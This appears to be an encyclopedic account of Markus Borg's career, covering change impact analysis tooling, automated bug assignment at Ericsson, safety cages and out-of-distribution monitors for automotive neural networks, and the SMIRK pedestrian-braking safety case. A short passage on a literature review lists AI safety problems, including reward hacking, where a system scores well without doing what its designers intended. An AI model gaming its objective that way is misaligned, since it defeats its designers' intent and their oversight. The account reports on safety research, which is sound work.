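# Markus Borg: career and research from Lund University to RISE and CodeScene

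## From programming at ABB to a doctorate on tracing software changes

Markus Borg is a Swedish researcher in software engineering, the discipline that studies how people build and maintain large computer programs. He works on two related problems: how machine learning can help people develop software, and how people can develop software that contains machine learning and still vouch for its quality and safety. His posts, in order, are these:

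- 2007 to 2010 (the dates on his own slides): software developer at ABB in Malmö, in southern Sweden.
- 2010 to 2015: doctoral student at Lund University, with a licentiate degree, the Swedish halfway stage to a doctorate, in 2012 and the doctorate itself in May 2015.
- 2015 to 2022: researcher at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden.
- Since 1 November 2022: principal researcher at the software company CodeScene, which announced the appointment in *We've recruited Markus Borg as Principal Researcher to lead company's research efforts*. He also holds an adjunct post at Lund.

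Borg studied computer science and engineering at LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, and then wrote software for ABB, a multinational maker of power and automation equipment. He recalled in Lund University's *Bringing order in the information space* that an offshoring policy shrank the development organisation in Malmö at the same time as a doctoral position opened at LTH. His manager at ABB suggested the position. Borg thanks him in the acknowledgements of *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2012), his licentiate thesis, where he still describes himself as "a software engineer on study leave".

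Borg's research subject came from his work as a developer, in which, he told Lund University, he had himself met "the challenge of finding the right information when needed". A large project has tens of thousands of requirements, design descriptions, test cases and code files, all of which change with the product and are usually kept in separate databases that work badly together. His doctoral thesis, *From Bugs to Decision Support* (Borg, 2015), starts from earlier research which found that software engineers spend 20 to 30 percent of their time consulting such stores and often still fail to find what they need.

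His early work at Lund concerned the gap between requirements, which state what a system should do, and verification and validation, which check that the system meets its specification and its users' needs. Borg and nine other researchers, with Elizabeth Bjarnason as first author, interviewed practitioners at six companies about keeping the two aligned. One obstacle they found was the large volume of information.

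One remedy is traceability, which means recording links between a project's requirements, code, tests and other documents. An engineer who changes a requirement can then look up the tests that check it. The idea goes back to a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering. Keeping the links up to date is tedious, and many developers who favour lighter, "agile" methods think it is not worth the effort. Researchers had therefore proposed tools that recover missing links by comparing texts. If a requirement and a test description share many unusual words, such a tool suggests a link between them.

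Borg spent much of his licentiate period examining how well these tools had been tested, and found the testing lacking. He, his supervisor Per Runeson and Anders Ardö reviewed 79 publications. Most of the experiments used fewer than 500 documents, many of them from student projects, and most involved no human users. Only one was a case study in industry. Borg concluded that the field needed trials in real projects and outlined one of his own, on a task that requires engineers to record links.

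### Change impact analysis at an automation company

That task was change impact analysis, which means working out which parts of a system and its documentation a change will affect. The general safety standard IEC 61508 requires it for changes to certified safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. So do the standards derived from it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry and ISO 26262 for cars. None of them specifies how to do the analysis, so each company develops its own procedure.

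Borg studied the procedure at a multinational power and automation company that he and his co-authors do not name. The company's product controls large industrial plants, for instance in oil and gas or pulp and paper, and has to run for months or years without interruption. It dates from the 1980s and contains more than a million lines of code. Hundreds of engineers work on it, mainly in Sweden and India.

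Before a release, the company must give an external assessor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The collected impact analyses are a central part of that evidence. Every change starts from an issue report, a ticket that records a defect or a requested change. Developers must fill in a form and attach it to the ticket before they commit new code.

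Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017), in *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*, reproduce the form, which has twelve questions. The developer states whether the problem is safety-critical, which versions contain it, and how the change affects the general functions of the system. Six of the questions call for explicit links:

- the modified code files, with their safety classification
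- the affected items in the code library
- the documents that need changes, such as requirements and design descriptions
- the test cases to run
- the user manuals to revise
- the requirements and functions that the test organisation must check again

The remaining questions concern the time the correction will take, the root cause, and how the developers could have avoided the problem.

Developers filled in such a form every week or two during a project, and each one took between fifteen minutes and several hours. The company's tools let engineers filter tickets by simple fields and search by keyword, but no search engine indexed the attached forms. Some developers disliked the work, and they seldom looked at their forms again once the reviewers had accepted them. One engineer told Borg that some colleagues "love to describe the whole world" and that the safety team then trimmed their answers.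 Otherwise, the engineer said, the assessor might demand enough re-implementation and testing to stall development for two years.

Borg and colleagues interviewed fourteen of the engineers and found that they looked for answers in different ways. Some searched the databases, some browsed, some asked colleagues and some followed recorded links. Several did not consider traceability particularly useful for the task that supposedly justifies its cost. Overall, the engineers tended to prefer support that let them work in their own way.

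### How ImpRec works

In the neglected forms, developers had recorded thousands of times over a decade which documents a given kind of problem affected. Borg, Pfahl and Runeson (2013), in *Analyzing Networks of Issue Reports*, had already examined about 20,000 issue reports in two tracking systems and found that the references between them formed complex networks. ImpRec, the tool at the centre of the doctoral thesis, uses such a network. Borg built it himself and evaluated it with Krzysztof Wnuk, Björn Regnell and Per Runeson.

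First, a program reads the old forms and picks out every document identifier, which it can do because the company requires a fixed format. The program uses the question's number to determine the kind of link. For example, an identifier in the answer about test cases must relate to verification. The resulting network held more than 32,000 issue reports, more than 13,000 impact analyses and almost 2,000 different documents and other items besides source code. Most earlier tools for impact analysis dealt only with code, but Borg left it out because the developers already knew it well.

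When a new issue report arrives, the developer pastes its title or description into ImpRec. Apache Lucene, a free search engine library, finds old issue reports with similar wording. From each of these, ImpRec follows the links to the documents that its impact analysis named, then moves on to related issue reports and collects the documents named there as well. Finally it ranks everything it has collected. A document earns a contribution from every similar report that leads to it:

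contribution = (α × centrality + (1 − α) × similarity) / (1 + level × penalty)

Similarity measures how closely the text of the new report matches that of the old report where the search began. Centrality measures how well connected the document is in the network. Level counts the steps from one issue report to another that ImpRec took before it reached the document, so a higher penalty ranks distant documents lower. The researchers set α and the penalty to suit the project. ImpRec ranks each document by the sum of its contributions.

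In an invented example, a controller loses contact with a sensor after a restart, α is 0.5, and the penalty is 1. The text search finds two old reports, P with a similarity of 0.8 and Q with 0.5. The analysis for P lists a requirements document and a test description, and the analysis for Q lists the same test description. P is also related to report R, whose analysis lists an architecture document.

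| Document (invented) | Centrality | Reached through | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test description | 0.4 | P and Q, directly | 0.60 + 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Requirements document | 0.2 | P, directly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Architecture document | 0.9 | P, then R (level 1) | 0.85 / 2 | 0.43 |

The test description comes first because two similar reports lead to it. The architecture document comes last because ImpRec needed an extra step to find it, even though it is by far the best connected of the three.

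### The simulation and the trial

Borg tested ImpRec first on historical data and then with working engineers. *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2016), a later journal article, reports both tests. For the first, he used twelve years of issue reports in their original order. ImpRec learned from the 4,249 impact analyses that developers had written before July 2010. Borg then gave it the titles of later issue reports, up to January 2012, and compared its suggestions with the 596 analyses that developers had written for them. Those analyses contained 320 links to documents other than code. A fifth of the links led to documents that nobody had listed before, which ImpRec could not suggest, so the highest attainable score was 80 percent.

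With its first settings, ImpRec placed 33 percent of the truly affected documents among its top five suggestions and about 40 percent among its top ten. Text similarity alone found less than 20 percent with lists shorter than ten, and ranking by centrality alone did even worse, so combining the two helped. Only about one in twenty suggestions in a list of ten was right, but most had to be wrong because the 596 analyses had only 320 links between them, or about half a link each.

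Borg compares these figures with those of other tools, but warns that the others predict changes to code in different projects. ImpactMiner, a tool by Gethers and colleagues, found 20 to 35 percent of the affected files in its top ten results on four open-source projects. Jimpa, by Canfora and Cerulo, ranged from 20 percent on one project to 90 percent on the Firefox browser. ImpRec's results fall within that range. Still, a list that omits six in ten affected documents can at most jog an engineer's memory, and cannot replace the engineer's own analysis in a safety case.

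The trial, which ran from March to December 2014, tested whether it did so. Borg invited all 60 developers at a Swedish site. Three volunteered, all from the same team, and he added that team's newest member. Seven engineers in India joined in August. Together they used ImpRec in 43 sessions, 33 of them in Sweden. They marked at least one suggestion as relevant in 30 of the 43 sessions. One developer in India had no impact analysis to write during the period and never opened the tool.

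The participants confirmed that 78 of the documents ImpRec suggested were affected, and 29 of these did not appear in the formal impact analyses. They also judged 66 old issue reports to be related to the one they were working on, of which 56 had no recorded connection to it. But they overlooked 19 of the 49 correct documents that ImpRec showed them. Few looked far down the list. One developer said that after ten or twelve suggestions "it turned wild", and another doubted having gone past the tenth.

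Between the Swedish and Indian trials, Borg systematically adjusted the tool's settings. In the replay, the new version listed 51 percent of the affected documents in its top twenty, clearly more than the old one, but it did slightly worse in the top ten. The improvement was in a part of the list that the Swedish developers hardly read. In his thesis, Borg warns against tuning a tool towards a single measure.

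The engineers' feedback was positive, with reservations. The Swedish team leader called the prototype "clearly useful" and saw promise in its links to requirements and system tests, where he thought developers were weak. A colleague on the team already knew about most of what ImpRec suggested. The team leader wanted it built into the issue tracker, and another developer said that people are more inclined to use a tool that is integrated in some way. Two of the Swedes said a tool must find 10 and 25 percent of the true impact, respectively, to be worth using, and ImpRec had exceeded both figures in the replay. In India, one developer got a list of related issues from many earlier versions of the system and learned that several people had already tried and failed to solve the same problem. The most junior participant found old crashes like the one he was working on and saw how his predecessors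 had fixed them.

The team leader also raised what is probably the most serious objection to the approach, that a tool that learns from old analyses will repeat their mistakes. If developers have forgotten a certain test specification for ten years, ImpRec will leave it out too.

The trial was small and did not settle whether ImpRec saved time or improved the analyses. The evidence that it was useful comes from what ten people clicked on and said. Borg had planned to measure time saved by how long it took from the assignment of an issue to the finished form, and quality by the number of later corrections to the form. He dropped both measures after the engineers told him that too many other things influenced them.

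### The doctoral thesis and issue assignment

The thesis addresses change impact analysis and issue assignment, which is deciding which team should handle a new issue report. In both tasks, large numbers of issue reports overwhelm people but give a learning program more to learn from. The thesis draws on more than 60,000 issue reports from five systems at two companies. Per Runeson supervised it with Björn Regnell, and Borg defended it, under the title *From Bugs to Decision Support*, on 8 May 2015, with Serge Demeyer of the University of Antwerp as opponent. By then he had 33 co-authors. Besides Runeson, Regnell and Wnuk, they included Dietmar Pfahl, whom he credits with teaching him many of the basic skills of research, and Leif Jonsson of the telecommunications company Ericsson, whom he met at a conference in 2013.

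Jonsson's research on issue assignment got further into industrial use than ImpRec did in its trial. Jonsson and Borg trained a combination of several classifiers on past issue reports. It named the right team in 50 to 85 percent of cases when they mixed old and new reports at random, but in only 15 to 65 percent when it had to predict later reports from earlier ones, as it would in practice. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next at Ericsson. In 2017 a developer there heard that turning the prototype into a product would take two weeks. A year later the tool was right about half the time, against 75 to 78 percent for the senior engineers who assigned reports by hand, and a manager threatened to close the project unless it reached 70 percent by November 2018. It did not, and the work stopped. The project recovered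 when the tool was limited to assigning reports for which its prediction was confident, with people handling the rest. It made its first assignment without human involvement on 10 April 2019, and by the end of that year it covered all the modules of Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems. It now assigns about 30 percent of incoming reports, with an accuracy of 75 percent. Teams within Ericsson resolve these about 21 percent faster, an estimate from a statistical model meant to separate the tool's effect from other causes. The teams working closest to the hardware were less pleased than those working at higher levels of the system. Ericsson had also replaced the combination of classifiers with logistic regression, a standard and much simpler method that was easier to maintain and nearly as accurate. The thesis had argued that a fast tool need not match human accuracy to be useful, but engineers at Ericsson,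 where a misdirected report can cross several layers of a very large organisation, took wrong assignments more seriously than that. They accepted the tool only once it could leave doubtful cases to people.

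## The move to RISE and to machine learning safety in cars

In 2015 Borg joined RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, a state-owned group of institutes that does applied research with companies and public bodies. According to CodeScene, he spent seven years there and worked with organisations in the car, automation, aviation, telecommunications and IT industries.

In MSR's *Markus Borg* (2018), a profile for a research conference, Borg wrote that he was moving from "machine learning for software engineering", the field of his doctorate, to "software engineering for machine learning". He wanted to adapt engineering practice to systems whose behaviour comes from data.

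Borg's research on traceability at Lund led him to machine learning safety in cars. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, relies on the kind of recorded links he had studied there. A manufacturer must show that the finished car satisfies every safety requirement, and an engineer can normally follow a link from a requirement to the source code that fulfils it. But carmakers wanted to use deep neural networks to interpret camera images. These models have many layers of adjustable weights, which a computer sets by training on examples. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and no engineer can identify the ones that make the car stop for a pedestrian.

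Borg took up the problem with Cristofer Englund and Boris Duran, who worked at a RISE institute in Gothenburg. The partners in their project, SMILE, were RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, the separate company Volvo Cars, and the engineering firms QRTECH and Semcon. The project received funding through a partnership between the Swedish government and the vehicle industry. Borg was also leading a work package in TESTOMAT, a European project on test automation.

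In 2017 he presented the traceability problem at a workshop in Kentucky. His two-page paper with Englund and Duran appeared in the proceedings, which Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017) edited as *Grand Challenges of Traceability*. The three researchers asked where the link from a requirement such as stopping for crossing pedestrians should end, and proposed three possible answers:

- At a safety cage, a monitor around the network that hands over to a simpler safe function when the input looks unfamiliar. Engineers could review the cage, but the network inside would stay unexplained.
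- Inside a model of the network that a human can interpret. This would come closest to a link into source code, but nobody could then say how and where in a large network a decision arose.
- At the training examples, for instance a million images of pedestrians crossing in different kinds of traffic. Such a link records what went into the training, but not what the network learned from it.

They did not choose between the answers. They planned to review the research literature and to ask engineers in the industry.

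### Why ISO 26262 fits neural networks badly

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how well the driver can control it and how severe the harm could be. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Functions that are not safety-critical need only ordinary quality management.

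For software, the standard requires code inspection and measurement of structural coverage, the share of the code's statements or branches that the tests have run. Both work because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, and an untested branch may hide a fault. With a trained network, the inspector has only a long list of numbers to read. The program that applies them does much the same arithmetic for every image, so a few test images can run nearly all of it without showing how the network will treat other images.

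Some researchers proposed counting how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Jens Henriksson of Semcon, with Berger and other colleagues, objected in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) that artificial test images can raise this count without resembling the unfamiliar input that a network receives in real use. Henriksson became Borg's main co-author on monitoring.

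Engineers in the SMILE workshops were unsure how to apply the standard either. They did not know whether a network counts as a software unit or a larger component, or how much test coverage would be enough. They also wondered whether they could treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates.

### *Safely Entering the Deep*

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), the main publication of the first SMILE project, describes the state of the field in 2017. It combines six workshops with industry partners, a literature review and a survey.

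The researchers began the review with 14 papers they found through Google Scholar. They followed references to older work and citations to newer work, and after four rounds they had 64 papers on checking the safety of autonomous systems that use machine learning. Twenty-nine dated from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace researchers were studying neural networks for flight control. Another 25 came from 2013 to 2016 and mostly concerned cars. Borg and his co-authors therefore advised carmakers to learn from aerospace, where engineers had already worked out, for example, that they must keep records of the training data and the network's design along with the code.

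Two of the fourteen starting papers came from research on the safety of AI in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists five problems:

- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended
- oversight of systems that people cannot check at every step
- safe exploration
- robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the training data and what the system meets in use

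Borg and his co-authors wanted a varied starting set and gave no separate reason for including this paper. They first planned to sort the problems in the literature under its five headings, but gave up because the headings did not cover what they found. The other paper, by Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys ways to make AI systems act in line with their operators' interests. Borg and his co-authors included it "to bring in a more philosophical perspective on safety". SMILE went on to work on the problem of distributional shift.

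Workshop participants kept returning to robustness, which they tended to translate as "something you can trust". As a simple example, the researchers used a camera that detects animals. The car may hit an animal the camera misses, or brake sharply for one that is not there and be struck from behind. The truck and car makers also wondered how far images from a car could be used to train a network for a truck, whose camera sits much higher.

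The survey reached 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, including 20 in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Twenty-nine called robustness extremely important, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to check machine learning in safety-critical systems. The team recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn groups, so the figures cannot represent the industry as a whole.

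Researchers and practitioners disagreed more about remedies than about problems. Researchers mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory and probabilistic methods. Practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them called extremely promising, and rated probabilistic methods lowest. An aerospace manager wrote of machine learning, "If the classifier is wrong, then it becomes a hazard", and added that the rest of the system must be prepared for it.

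### The safety cage

The safety cage was SMILE's proposal for such preparation. The idea was older: Heckemann and colleagues had suggested cages for cars in 2011, and Adler and colleagues had described a similar "safety supervisor" in 2016. In the SMILE version, the cage works as follows:

1. The camera image goes to the network, which interprets it, and also to the monitor.
2. The monitor calculates an anomaly score, a number for how unlike the training data the input seems to be. Some monitors calculate it from the image itself, others from the network's response to it.
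3. If the score is below a threshold that the engineers have set, the car uses the network's answer.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the cage rejects the answer and switches to a function without machine learning. This might bring the car to a stop with as little risk as possible, or keep it going with fewer capabilities.

The cage also offered a way around the mismatch with ISO 26262. The standard allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between redundant parts of a system. In *SMILE*, the project's public report, Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) planned to develop the complex function containing the network under ordinary quality management, while the cage would carry the strict integrity level. Since the cage would be comparatively simple and deterministic, engineers could check it with traditional methods, or perhaps prove it correct mathematically. The cage would also collect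 the images that were hardest for the network, and engineers could use these images for further training.

The workshop participants strongly encouraged the team to pursue this plan, and carmakers already used the concept of a safety cage in their vehicles. Borg and his co-authors also believed that neural network technology was ready to detect unfamiliar input. SMILE II worked on the monitor. SMILE III developed the cage further and ran from April 2020 to March 2022 with about 6.1 million kronor from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, according to the agency's *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*. SMILE III also produced SMIRK, an emergency braking system for use in a simulator.

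### Can the monitor detect unfamiliar input?

The certification plan works only if the monitor is simpler than the network. A monitor that checks a car's speed compares one number with a limit, but the SMILE monitor has to judge whether a whole image resembles the training data. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a familiar street looks like, just as nobody can for a pedestrian.

Henriksson, Borg and their co-authors tested two monitors during SMILE II. They trained two well-known image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained each classifier three times, each time with more help to cope with new images. The unfamiliar pictures for the test came from another collection, Tiny ImageNet.

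The simpler monitor subtracts the network's highest category probability from one, so an image gets a high anomaly score when that probability is low. The other, OpenMax, learns the typical pattern of outputs for each category and rejects an image whose outputs differ too much from that pattern.

The monitors generally worked better on more accurate networks. One common measure is the chance that a monitor scores a random unfamiliar picture higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. For the simpler monitor, this chance rose from 0.81 on the least accurate network, which classified 86 percent of test pictures correctly, to 0.87 on the most accurate, which classified almost 95 percent correctly.

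For a safety cage, however, the number of false alarms matters too. When the threshold was set so that the monitors wrongly rejected 5 percent of the familiar images, they caught at most 42 percent of the unfamiliar ones, and none in three of the twelve combinations of monitor and training run. A car that stopped relying on its camera for one familiar image in twenty would hardly be usable, and it would still let most of the unfamiliar images through.

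The monitors also missed more unfamiliar pictures when the network was most accurate during training. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training examples and becomes overconfident about pictures unlike them. The test also contributed, because some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures resembled those in CIFAR-10.

The certification plan has a further difficulty because both monitors depend on the output of the network they check, so they can fail when the network is confidently wrong. The researchers also had to refit the monitors at each stage of training, and small changes in a network could noticeably alter how strict its monitor had to be, so a manufacturer could not certify a monitor once and then retrain the network freely. An autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct its training images and does badly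 on others, can check the image directly. But an autoencoder is usually a neural network too, so reviewers would again have to assess trained weights. The researchers still wanted a safety requirement that made a monitor mandatory, but they wrote that monitors for autonomous driving were "not yet sufficiently understood".

The next test used real street scenes. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, took three networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. All three had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of images mostly from German cities. The monitor could reject individual pixels according to their Mahalanobis distance:

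distance = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

Here o is the network's output for the pixel, a list of probabilities for the 19 classes. μ is the average output for correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class, and S describes how those outputs vary. A deviation from μ therefore counts for more where the training outputs varied little.

The researchers set two hypothetical requirements. The risk, a measure of wrongly labelled and missed pixels, must not exceed 15 percent, and at least 50 percent of the pixels must keep a label. The table gives the percentage of pixels that kept a label after the monitor reduced the risk to 15 percent. DeepLab-M and DeepLab-R are two versions of the same network design.

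| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab-M | DeepLab-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, images not used in training | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, larger set | 94.6 | 62.2 | 98.3 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, smaller set | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

To meet the risk limit, the monitor had to reject very little on Cityscapes but almost everything on the American and Israeli images. PSPNet was the most accurate of the three networks on Cityscapes but much worse than DeepLab-R on the American images, so accuracy on Cityscapes did not show which network would perform best on other collections. On several collections, a stricter threshold even increased PSPNet's risk, because the monitor removed correct labels and left wrong ones.

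These figures overstate the monitor's performance in one way, because the researchers tried sixty thresholds on each image separately, which a car cannot do on the road. They also understate it, because the datasets differ in more than the streets they show. Some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does.

The method was more convincing as a check before release. If a network cannot meet its requirements on images from a certain region, engineers can add training data or exclude that region from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a driving function is meant to work. Henriksson and colleagues also point out that rejecting an answer does not remove the danger, because the car must still do something cautious. They recommend the distance as one safety measure among many. That is a smaller role than in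 the 2017 plan, where a strictly certified cage would have let engineers develop the network less strictly.

### New standards for AI in cars

In 2018 Borg and his co-authors did not believe in "any quick fixes to patch ISO 26262". They expected that closing the gap would probably require new standards, and they have largely been proved right.

The first new document, ISO/PAS 21448, appeared in January 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. It deals with hazards that arise when a function works as built but is not good enough, for example when a camera system fails to identify a pedestrian, whereas ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that the standards organisation ISO issues quickly to meet an urgent need and must either turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw.

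In December 2024, ISO published a document specifically for AI, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It lists inadequate outputs separately from random hardware errors, which bears on the workshop participants' question about wrong classifications. The document does not replace ISO 26262, and it includes a clause on applying that series to AI systems. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail. Manufacturers probably still have to work out for themselves how much testing a particular network needs.

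ISO/PAS 8800 remained in this provisional form throughout 2025, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO has abandoned two earlier projects to revise the specification in parts, and on 7 October 2026 it registered work on a full international standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the terms, and *Part 2* is to set general requirements. A separate report on applying the 2024 specification to uses in cars has been in preparation since June 2026, according to the project page *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* from DIN, the German standards body. Under the six-year rule, ISO has until December 2030 to replace the specification with a full standard.

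## SMIRK, a safety case for a pedestrian braking system

The new standards leave each company to work out its own safety case for machine learning, and researchers had hardly any public examples to study. In SMILE III, Borg and his partners therefore built SMIRK, an open system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's machine learning component. Borg and his colleagues believe it was the first fully open one for a driver-assistance system. Anyone can download the program, the safety documents and 185 gigabytes of images.

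RISE worked with four engineering firms in Gothenburg: Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech. Semcon led the machine learning development with support from RISE. Engineers from Infotiv, who had taken no part in that development, led the independent testing. Jens Henriksson of Semcon is the second author of the safety case. Kasper Socha, who worked at RISE and Lund University, is the first author of the article that presents the software, *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022). Borg, Henriksson and Socha together judged whether two of the final tests had passed.

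The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the project. So the team removed most traces of each partner's contribution and accepted that this weakened the research.

### Where SMIRK is meant to work

The team chose the simplest operational design domain it could, so that a complete argument would be feasible:

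- **Road:** asphalt, single-lane, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder, in a rural setting with open green fields
- **Driving:** at most 70 km/h, with no surrounding traffic
- **Objects:** none except at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h
- **Environment:** clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, headlights off and no dirt on the sensors

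The pedestrian must also be upright, because the team did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road. A human driver stays in charge of the car, and SMIRK can only brake.

### One braking decision

Suppose that the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian steps into its path 55 metres ahead.

1. The radar reports an object. SMIRK divides the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing and gets a time to collision of 3.7 seconds. This is below the limit of 4 seconds, so SMIRK checks the latest camera image.
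2. YOLOv5, an open-source neural network for finding objects in images, draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.448.
3. An anomaly detector, in this case an autoencoder, examines the contents of the box. If the mean squared difference between the original and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object as out-of-distribution input.
4. A set of hand-written rules rejects physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
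5. If the combined result is convincing enough, SMIRK brakes with full power. Otherwise it does nothing, and the driver has to react.

Steps 3 and 4 are SMIRK's safety cage. In the original SMILE plan, a cage would hand over to a simpler safe function, but here it only prevents braking. The reason is in the hazard analysis, where the partners together identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The rating for ghost braking makes more sense on a real road than in SMIRK's own domain, where there is no car behind.

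Once the cage has rejected an object, even by mistake, SMIRK ignores that object from then on, whatever later images show. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

### ISO 21448 and AMLAS

The team followed two guides. One of them, ISO 21448, is the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and it covers the whole braking system. Developers ask what harm the system could do and which conditions could trigger it. They test the dangerous scenarios they know of, then search for unknown ones, and change the design until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

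AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers only the machine learning component of a system. It has six stages. Developers first establish which of the system's safety requirements the component must fulfil, and then turn these into measurable requirements. Next they specify and collect the data, and then train the model. In the fifth stage they test the model on data not used in its development, and in the sixth they test it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with an argument that divides a claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. The method calls for 34 documents and other items. The York researchers gave the SMIRK team a workshop on it but did not take part in the work.

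### From a hazard to a test result

The hazard of a missed pedestrian shows how the argument works. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The recognition component must therefore identify the pedestrian whenever the time to collision is below 4 seconds. The team made this measurable by requiring 93 percent accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. That led to requirements on the data, including that the images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

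The team wrote scripts that sent eight simulated characters across the road or along it. The crossings started at ten distances from the car, and the characters moved at four speeds and seven angles. Each character appeared in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed geometric shapes such as cones and cubes, for which SMIRK should not brake.

A matrix links each requirement on the component to the data requirements that support it. In 2017, Borg, Englund and Duran asked where such links should end if nobody can read the network. In SMIRK, the links for missed pedestrians lead to the training data, and those for ghost braking lead mainly to the safety cage.

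The network learned from two men and a woman. For the independent test, Infotiv used 208,884 images with three characters it had never seen: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. A detection counted as correct if the network's box overlapped sufficiently with the true one:

overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.5

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
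|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the result, because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. SMIRK found about 98 percent of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

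Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row is doubtful. The 2022 text requires 99 percent of the five-image runs to have no more than one miss, which would allow only 1 percent to fail. The results table uses a limit of 3 percent. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit.

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections. The detector removed 307 of them within 80 metres, including all the geometric shapes. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. Each character appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed him in more than 8 percent of his images at this range. SMIRK still met the limit of 7 percent because it applied to all pedestrians together, and few detections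 of the woman and the child were rejected. The construction worker probably looked unfamiliar because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The team checked the limits separately for children but not for him, and did not include the problem in its log of known errors.

The log includes children and partly hidden pedestrians. SMIRK found 99.4 percent of the children within 80 metres but only 76 percent of those farther away, who fill only a few pixels. It also had trouble with pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. The network alone found 84 percent of them, and 78 percent remained after the anomaly detector rejected some detections.

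The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25. It did not brake for a shape in any of 13 further scenarios, and it passed when the team randomly varied the scenarios' numerical values by up to 10 percent.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both tests counted as passed because the requirement was to brake, and braking cannot always prevent a collision.

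### What the team learned

The main lesson was about simulated training data. A camera on a real road records countless things that are not pedestrians, but a simulator contains only what somebody puts there. The network could not distinguish pedestrians from geometric shapes until the team added images of cylinders to its training data. Borg and colleagues regard it as an open question how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data. The radar was also simplified, with one echo for all pedestrians and another for all shapes, so more realistic echoes might have changed the results of the system tests.

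Even team members found the test measures confusing. If the network draws too small or too large a box around a pedestrian, the test counts the detection as false, even though braking would be right. The team advises other projects to teach their staff what the figures mean.

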